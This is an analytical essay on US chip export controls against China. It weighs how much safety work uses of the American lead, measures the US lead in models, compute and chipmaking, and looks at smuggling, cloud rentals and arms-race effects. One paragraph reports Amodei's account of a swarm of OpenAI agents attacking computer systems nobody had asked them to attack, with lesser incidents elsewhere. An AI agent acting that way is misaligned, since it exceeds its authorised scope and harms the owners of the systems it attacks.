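Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI safety community, thought by contrast that safety would use up little of the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills of the time called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous skills and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that this would add about 1% to the cost of training, and the next round of laws perhaps another 1%.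 An American developer that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one 9.8 times as large.

The loss is three to six days by Alexander's conversion, assuming that time grows with the logarithm of compute. He contrasted this with a proposal to sell China advanced chips, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected to reduce the compute advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would be a loss of roughly eight to seventeen months.

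Alexander was answering people who opposed safety laws for fear of losing to China, and his figures are a good reply to those who also favoured selling chips to China. But they don't give much support to the idea that American developers need a longer lead to be safe. If safety measures delay developers by only a few days, almost any lead is long enough. A long lead matters only for precautions that cause long delays, such as holding back a finished model for months, and the bills he discussed did not require those.

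He assumed for the purposes of the essay that there was a race, and he conceded that stricter safety laws might cause America to lose its lead, perhaps in the 2030s, if China had solved its chip shortage by then. He was more skeptical that a large American lead would frighten China into catching up faster, an idea he called "too 4D chess for me".

### Other reasons to want China behind

Some supporters would have wanted the controls even if nobody used the lead to work on safety, partly because they wanted fewer developers at the frontier. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek had now joined them. With fewer competitors, an accident can happen in fewer places and any agreement needs fewer parties. A Chinese competitor also adds more difficulty than another American one, because it is outside American jurisdiction.

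Some strategists also welcomed the controls because they believed American companies cared more about safety. In October 2022 one effective altruist preferred that OpenAI or DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, build human-level AI first, because both had spoken openly about the risk of extinction and invested in preventing it. They also thought American officials were easier to persuade, since most people making the case for AI risk wrote in English. A second person asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American one, or would be worse at regulating AI companies. The first conceded that the answer was unclear. A third pointed out that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research institute, had published principles in May 2019 that warned against a malicious AI race and called for research into the risks of superintelligence, meaning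 AI far more capable than any person.

Amodei was still making this comparison four years later. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". In the same September 2026 essay, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but these incidents are evidence that their precautions fall short.

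Distrust of authoritarian government was a separate reason, and in Amodei's January 2025 essay it was the main one. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, it and the United States would both have extremely capable AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. Combined with its industrial base, this could give China a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei was unsure whether their lead would last, but thought it might become durable because AI systems would help build better AI systems. He said the aim was to deny China military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

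This reason fits poorly with the argument for using the lead to work on safety. American developers would make a temporary lead last by using their best models to build the next ones as fast as they could, but working on safety would require them to hold back from doing so. Amodei's suggestion of using six months of a two-year lead for safety is a compromise, and a government that cares mostly about military power has little reason to accept it.

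Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, sees another contradiction. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If American developers lose control of their systems, a lead over China will not give the United States the power Amodei hopes for. The fear of a Chinese dictatorship with advanced AI is therefore a reason to want a democracy to build safe AI first, but only a weak reason to want it to be first regardless of safety.

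Anthropic has pressed this case in Washington. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that Amodei compared the plan to sell China H200 chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

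Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This interest does not refute Amodei's argument, but Anthropic would have a reason to support the controls even if American developers used none of their lead to work on safety.

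### Chips as a bargaining counter

Some supporters hoped to use the controls to get a pause that both the United States and China would observe. In early 2026 an effective altruist who worked on export control policy argued that China would agree to a pause only if the alternative was a race it was losing. They reasoned that countries give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not before it, so the United States should keep its advantage in compute until it had a deal. They also thought that the controls had already done their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would not restore China's trust.

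A critic replied that the Biden administration had imposed the controls for reasons other than negotiating a pause, and that the Trump administration was even less interested in one. The critic thought that the United States already had plenty of leverage over China but lacked trust, and that lifting the controls would restore some of that trust.

Giving up the controls first would weaken the American position in talks, as their defenders argue, but the controls work as leverage only if Washington is prepared to trade them away, and many of their supporters are not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If China expects the controls to stay whatever it agrees to, they give it no reason to sign a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*,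 argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown.

Amodei has become somewhat more hopeful about talks. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the US and China would race by default, and that treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought only truly convincing evidence of danger would change that, and told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to produce it. In November 2026 he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he listed coordination with China as one of three parts of his plan, and welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents.

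His demands on chips have grown stricter over the same period. In February 2025 he was less worried about Chinese companies that rented American chips in foreign data centres, because the owner could cut them off at once. A company that holds the chips can keep training new models, and a country with the machines to make chips is in a stronger position still. By September 2026, Stan reports, he was asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony.

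### Whether companies spend the lead

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a small test of the lead argument's final step when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

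Anthropic is spending about as much calendar time as the lead argument predicts. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead in models, the share Amodei had suggested to ChinaTalk, but only about an eighth of a twelve-month lead. Part of that time goes to protecting the weights from theft, which helps preserve the lead as well as make the model safe.

The delay appears much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is less than 2% of a six-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

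Amodei also proposed waiting periods to target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait before using it in research on the next one. He suggested that the law initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. In the meantime, Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effect on the full automation of AI research and on the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

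| Measure | Who would follow it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Anthropic, from November 2026 | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work, 37 days to superintelligence |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | All frontier companies, if Congress made it law | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work; 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait |

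A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In the estimate for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

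The pretraining delay probably understates what Anthropic is giving up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety. A developer can use up its lead this way without stopping anything, and an estimate of a six-week delay doesn't include that loss.

Even so, the available time falls well short of what Amodei said he wanted. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Bauschard, Amodei also argues in that essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, American companies could gain a year at most by using all of it. They would need a longer lead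 or an agreement with China to gain two.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead allows, so it would probably require an international deal. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious, and would try to slow China down only if negotiations failed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains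 that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The six-week delay is also weak evidence that the chip controls made American developers more careful. It is shorter than the few months that can separate one American company from another, and shorter than even half the lead over China that Amodei describes. Anthropic could probably have delayed that long without the controls. A 90-day wait for every American company, which is still only a proposal for legislation, would use much more of the lead over China, so a longer lead would matter more in that case.

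## Have the controls lengthened the US lead?

The United States has a large lead over China in compute and a small one in models. Since 2022, American data centres have received about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best public American ones on most measures, and the gap had been wider in 2023. The controls probably account for part of the lead in compute. Their effect on models is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy any chip.

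### The lead in models

Researchers usually measure a lead in models as the time between a model's release and the release of the first rival to match its score on a set of tests. Recent comparisons are mostly between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

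In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores old and new models on one scale, produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because a lag measured this way grows daily until the next release, published estimates differ partly because researchers measured on different dates. Measured on the day of release, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and, later, 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

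*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) does the same with a cybersecurity version of the index. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

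| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, all skills | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models | About 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, all skills | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
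| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models, all skills | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, secret tests | 8–10 months |

The longer estimates are probably more accurate for everyday use. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on secret ones. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

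It is less clear that Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. It also judged that GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, which suggests that it was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

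American companies have not released their strongest models. Raschka notes that they may have reached Kimi's score in private before they did so in public. The American lead in developing models is therefore longer than the lead in selling them, by roughly the time the companies hold back a finished model. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but outsiders can't say for how long.

The available measurements closest to October 2022 date from May 2023. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the best American models then led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, and that the gap had shrunk to 2.7% by the 2026 edition of the index. This change exaggerates China's progress, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. May 2023 is also a favorable starting point for the United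 States, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only two months earlier. Still, none of these sources contains evidence that the US lead in publicly released models was longer in 2026 than in 2023.

### The lead in compute

Epoch AI, which tracks where AI chips end up, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It also reported that additions to world capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American capacity grew at the same rate, the sevenfold gap between the two countries equals a little over two years of growth, and China now has about as much AI compute as the United States had in late 2024.

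Epoch AI's count begins in 2022, so it cannot show whether China's share has fallen since the controls began. The lack of earlier data has little effect on estimates of today's lead, because the great majority of the world's AI chips were installed after the count began, but it makes the cause of the lead much harder to determine.

China is much closer to the US in buildings and electricity than in AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimated in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that data centres of every kind would have 56 gigawatts of capacity in the US and over 24 in China at the end of 2026. That is a ratio of a little over two to one, compared with seven to one for AI compute. The comparison is loose because much of this capacity runs ordinary websites and business software, but it fits the view that China is short of good chips more than of data centres to put them in.

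The difference is greater for the largest single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to guess which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

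All these figures count chips by location. Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, so the US lead in usable compute is smaller than its lead in installed compute.

### The lead in chipmaking

In 2020, Khan and Flynn estimated that SMIC was about five years behind the best fabs. SMIC survived the restrictions on its 14-nanometre line, and in 2026 it was making AI chips for Huawei that were comparable to Nvidia's chips from four years earlier.

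Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about one seventh the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. Combining the gaps in chip numbers and performance, they concluded that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, a 25-fold gap equals about three and a half years of growth, close to their judgement that Huawei is about four years behind in both chip performance and total output.

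Somala and Bye expect the gap to stay at about four years until 2030. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because the controls keep it from buying the necessary lithography machines. Somala and Bye think Chinese replacements are unlikely before the 2030s. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips, wiring chips together in groups of 8,192, and, from 2030, stacking layers of circuits. Nvidia is expected to stack its own circuits two years sooner.

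Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites figures from the Institute for Progress that put Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or 1% to 2% of American production. Part of the difference arises because American production includes chips that Google and others design for themselves, as well as Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is very hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's numbers, under which a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

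Some of Huawei's chips also depend little on SMIC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, traced part of the output to stockpiled dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, and to continued production at TSMC. They considered high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck. Huawei's recent sales are therefore an unreliable measure of what Chinese fabs can produce alone.

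Forecasts made before the controls have a mixed record. Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of building a complete equipment industry "bleak", and they have been right about lithography so far. They also described a scenario in which fabs would close because they could not get foreign repairs. This has not happened to SMIC, though the United States never imposed the 45-nanometre limit that they had assumed. The White House officials who designed the rule expected a small early restriction to have large effects later. The effect on compute may well have been large, but by late 2026 the US lead in models had not grown by as much.

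### What weakened the controls

Chinese fabs had stocked up on machines before the October 2022 controls, and Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek kept the chips they already had.

Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market were a larger source. The Institute for Progress counted orders from three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, and warned that the deliveries would more than double China's stock of that chip. It compared the orders to six of the largest AI clusters in the world at the time. The comparison seems to be based on the number of chips, but an H20 has only about 15% of the H200's raw processing power. The orders were therefore equivalent to roughly 200,000 H200s for training, and to considerably more for running finished models.

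Smuggling turned out to be bigger than some supporters of the controls had thought possible. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At 25 megawatts for every 20,000 H100s, that is enough power for roughly 1.2 million of them. They would cost around $24 billion at about $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek. This conversion is rough, since many of the chips are probably newer models and the 1.5 gigawatts may include cooling, but the result is well above the $10 billion of smuggling that Amodei argued in January 2025 would be hard to hide. Either smuggling was easier to hide than he thought, or it was hard to hide and nobody stopped it.

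*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. The report gives an idea of what the buyers wanted, but Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if the deal happened, 32 servers are far too few to explain how Moonshot trained its models.

The South China Morning Post estimated that Chinese companies would have remote access, through chips rented abroad, to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is higher than any of the estimates above for Huawei's total output that year. The true quantity is uncertain because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*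 could only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

Individual deals are easier to trace. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of the chips in Norway, leased from the British company Nscale. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, would use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. At Cottier and Bye's rate of about 2.5 H100s for each chip of that generation, Tencent's chips equal about 15,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of the computing capacity of the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

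Chinese developers got more compute through stockpiles, smuggling and rentals, and they also learned to need less of it. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a congressional committee on China, described several of their methods for using less. Many Chinese models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process. DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others in a text, so that long documents take much less computing and memory.

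Epoch AI's data show that models with similar capabilities can differ greatly in training compute. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, which scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a few weeks later, scored 138.7 after about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, nearly ninety times as many. R1 reasons at length before it answers, which shifts some of the computing from training to use, so comparing training compute alone overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. American companies have also trained models efficiently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached the same score in August 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. American companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

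Distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Chinese models stay so close behind American ones. Published methods help in much the same way, since a follower needs only enough compute to reproduce the leader's discovery. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

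The Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) disagreed in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot had credited Kimi K3's improvement to its own architecture, and it improved the model again in October 2026, after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is a fair reply to the claim that distillation explains everything, but it doesn't settle how much distillation helped, because Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier, and the new defences may not work very well.

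### What would have happened without the controls

A small US lead in models does not prove that the controls failed. A four-month lead would be entirely due to the controls if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up by now. But the controls would have added nothing if Chinese developers would have been four months behind anyway, because it takes roughly that long to reproduce an American company's work. Test scores would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing between them requires other evidence.

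Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by the Institute for Progress. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described limited access to chips. These executives have a reason to complain because they would like the controls lifted, but a company that wants investors and customers has little to gain from announcing a shortage of its most important input.

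Their purchases support what they say. Blablová and Rahman reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in November 2026. Companies with enough chips at home would not need to pay smugglers' prices or rent machines in Norway.

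She Zongming noticed that between late July and late October 2026, Chinese developers released only small, fast versions of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagships. This may be another sign of a compute shortage, but an ordinary gap between model generations would produce the same pattern.

The controls withheld a substantial amount of compute from China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's previous generation of chips could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. Both organisations argue for strict controls, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact numbers, because a buyer willing to pay well above the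 normal price for a chip would certainly have bought more at the normal price.

The sevenfold gap in compute is not necessarily all due to the controls. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to the AI Index. American companies would therefore have bought far more chips under any export policy. The controls themselves affect the investment figures, since investors have less reason to fund a company that cannot buy chips, and the figures leave out Chinese state money. Even so, China's share of the world's AI compute would probably have been well below America's without the controls.

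The case that the controls have done little for the US lead in models rests on how small that lead is relative to the US advantage in compute. Lambert (2026), in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, found it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. By Alexander's conversion rate, cutting a tenfold advantage in compute to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months. The actual lead was already shorter than that on most measures, so his rate implies that China would have overtaken the United States if it had been able to buy more chips, but there is little other evidence for this. More probably, an extra chip does less for a follower's model than the scaling laws would suggest, because followers also learn from the leader.

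CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* offered an explanation under which the controls could have more effect later. To keep up, a country needs enough chips for one very large training run, which it can have even if its total is far below its rival's. CSIS thought China could match American runs of about 100,000 chips and possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. The largest American site is approaching that level sooner than CSIS's range suggested. By Cottier and Bye's ratio, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s, while the largest Chinese sites they found are at or slightly above 81,000. If training runs grow as large as the sites, Chinese developers will find it harder to keep up than they did in 2025.

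The October 2022 rule also had less time to affect Chinese models than its date suggests. Nvidia could still sell the A800 in China for another year and the H20 until April 2025, and developers use chips for several years after buying them. Even without smuggling, the rule's full effect would have been delayed.

Model scores also don't measure how much work each country can get out of its models. A developer with seven times as many chips can serve more customers, run more experiments and use more copies of an equally good model to do research.

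On balance, the controls have very probably increased the US lead in compute and have probably lengthened its lead in models a little, more likely by months than years. They could have added years only if Chinese developers, given more chips, would have overtaken their American rivals by a wide margin. But Chinese developers benefit from following the Americans, and would have lost that benefit once they were ahead.

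The US lead may soon grow. In late November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). But even a clear widening in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the chip controls, because the American government and AI companies moved against smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation in the same month (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

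## Have the controls deepened an AI arms race?

The controls have probably deepened Chinese leaders' distrust of the United States and brought customers to Chinese chipmakers, but there is little sign that they led the Chinese government to race to build AGI. The two governments' first talks on AI safety failed in 2024, partly because the Chinese side wanted to discuss the controls. They agreed to new talks in 2026, with most of the controls still in force. Much of the rivalry began before October 2022, so it is hard to say how much of it the controls caused.

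### How racing can use up a longer lead

Arms-race dynamics can cancel the extra safety time that a longer lead provides. In the earlier example, with invented numbers, American developers have a 12-month lead in models and spend half of it, six months, on safety. Suppose that the controls raise the lead to 18 months but also convince the developers that they are in a race, so they hold more of the lead in reserve. If they spend a third of it on safety, they still get six months of safety work, and if they spend a quarter, they get only four and a half.

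The break-even share is the original safety time divided by the new lead.

| Lead in models with the controls | Share that still gives six months for safety | Safety time if developers spend a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 46% | 3.25 months |
| 15 months | 40% | 3.75 months |
| 18 months | 33% | 4.5 months |
| 24 months | 25% | 6 months |

If the controls lengthen the lead only slightly, a small cut in the share of it that developers spend on safety can cancel the benefit. With a gain of one month, cutting that share from 50% to 45% leaves less time for safety than before. The controls have probably added months rather than years, so the first rows of the table are closer to the actual case than the last.

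China's reaction can also shorten the lead directly. If Chinese developers speed up enough to cut an expected 18-month lead to 14 months, the break-even share rises to 43%. The example also leaves out how careful Chinese developers are. If they take less care in order to catch up, the risk grows even if American developers spend the same amount of time on safety.

### The signal to Beijing

Within days of the October 2022 announcement, one effective altruist warned that the controls would lead China to put even more talent and money into AI, because Chinese leaders would conclude that the United States considered AI central to future military power and believed it was in an AI arms race with China. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who supported the controls, also read them as a sign that the Biden administration believed the large claims people made about AI.

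The effective altruist admitted to being no expert on China, and some of their own evidence counted against their argument. They had taught online classes at a Chinese university for the previous couple of years. Before the rule existed, many of their students already thought that competition with other countries was central to China's AI strategy, and treated learning about AI as a patriotic duty.

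Chinese leaders saw the controls as hostile. *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) reported that the rule alarmed China and that President Xi accused the United States of a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain his country. Xi's complaint covers much more than chips, but a ban that applied to every civilian company in China made his complaint easier to believe.

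There is much less evidence of a race to AGI than of resentment. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, reviews China's official plans. The most comprehensive of them, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which any serious state effort to build AGI would require.

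Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, though a computing project on the scale that Americans think AGI needs would be hard to hide. The controls may also partly explain why no race is visible. According to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little capital to commit everything to scaling. If she is right, the controls gave Chinese leaders a stronger motive to race but also made racing harder.

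### Self-reliance

Khan and Flynn warned in 2020 that a ban on finished chips would send Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers. Ansgar Baums used this argument to criticize the October 2022 rule in a February 2024 essay for the Stimson Center. He quoted the Chinese managing director of a large European chemicals supplier, who called the blockade a "major strategic miscalculation", and a partner at a Chinese investment fund, who called it "great news". Baums expected Huawei to help a whole sector advance by sending its engineers to help Chinese suppliers improve.

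Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the same danger soon after the announcement. In the council's late 2022 podcast *The U.S.-China Economic Cold War, With Sebastian Mallaby*, he compared the chip controls to an American ban on satellite exports. In the 1990s American companies accounted for 73% of the world's satellite exports, and Chinese rockets launched some of their satellites. Congress stopped this trade after learning that the companies had shared technical information with Chinese engineers while investigating failed launches. China then worked with satellite makers in other countries, which improved with the extra business, and by Mallaby's account China eventually overtook the United States.

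The satellite comparison shows why American officials needed allies, but it is weaker for finished chips than for chipmaking machines. China could replace American satellites because other countries were free to sell their own. The foreign direct product rule prevents a Taiwanese fab from replacing Nvidia's chips in the same way. Mallaby also described a case that suggests catching up can be slow. In the 1980s the US government backed an industry consortium to reduce faults in American chipmaking. After six or seven years the faults had fallen, but Japanese companies had improved too, so the gap remained. He still thought it complacent to assume that China would not catch up, because he expected its government to spend far more.

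Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf defended the rule on this point in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). Wolf had run the American export control system from 2010 to 2017. They agreed that the controls would increase Beijing's urge to replace foreign technology, but wrote that "China cannot will its way to autarky". It had fallen well short of the domestic production targets it set in 2015, and corruption had held the industry back. China also lacked components, skills and knowledge that money alone could not supply.

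China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. Baums dates the first Chinese strategy papers on the subject to 2009. A 2014 government guideline created the national chip fund, which raised roughly $20 billion and then another $32 billion in 2019, but the early results were poor.

Baums's claim that the controls succeeded where this money had failed is convincing about customers, since companies could no longer buy the best foreign chips. He also credits the controls with drawing the Communist Party leadership's attention to the industry. But his evidence is a crackdown in which investigators pursued half a dozen managers for corruption in the summer of 2022, before the October rule. The crackdown may have been a reaction to the earlier sanctions on Huawei.

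Better evidence that American policy changed Beijing's behaviour comes from 2026, when the Trump administration offered to let China have powerful chips again. The newsletter AI Central reported that Chinese customs agents were told in January to block imports of Nvidia's H200. Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while the American licence terms required the chips to stay in China, so companies could not comply with both. According to Brookings, Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May because Beijing objected.

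MacCarthy (2026) explains in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese officials see American chips as a weakness Washington can exploit whenever it wants, and would rather put up with worse chips for a time than depend on the United States permanently.

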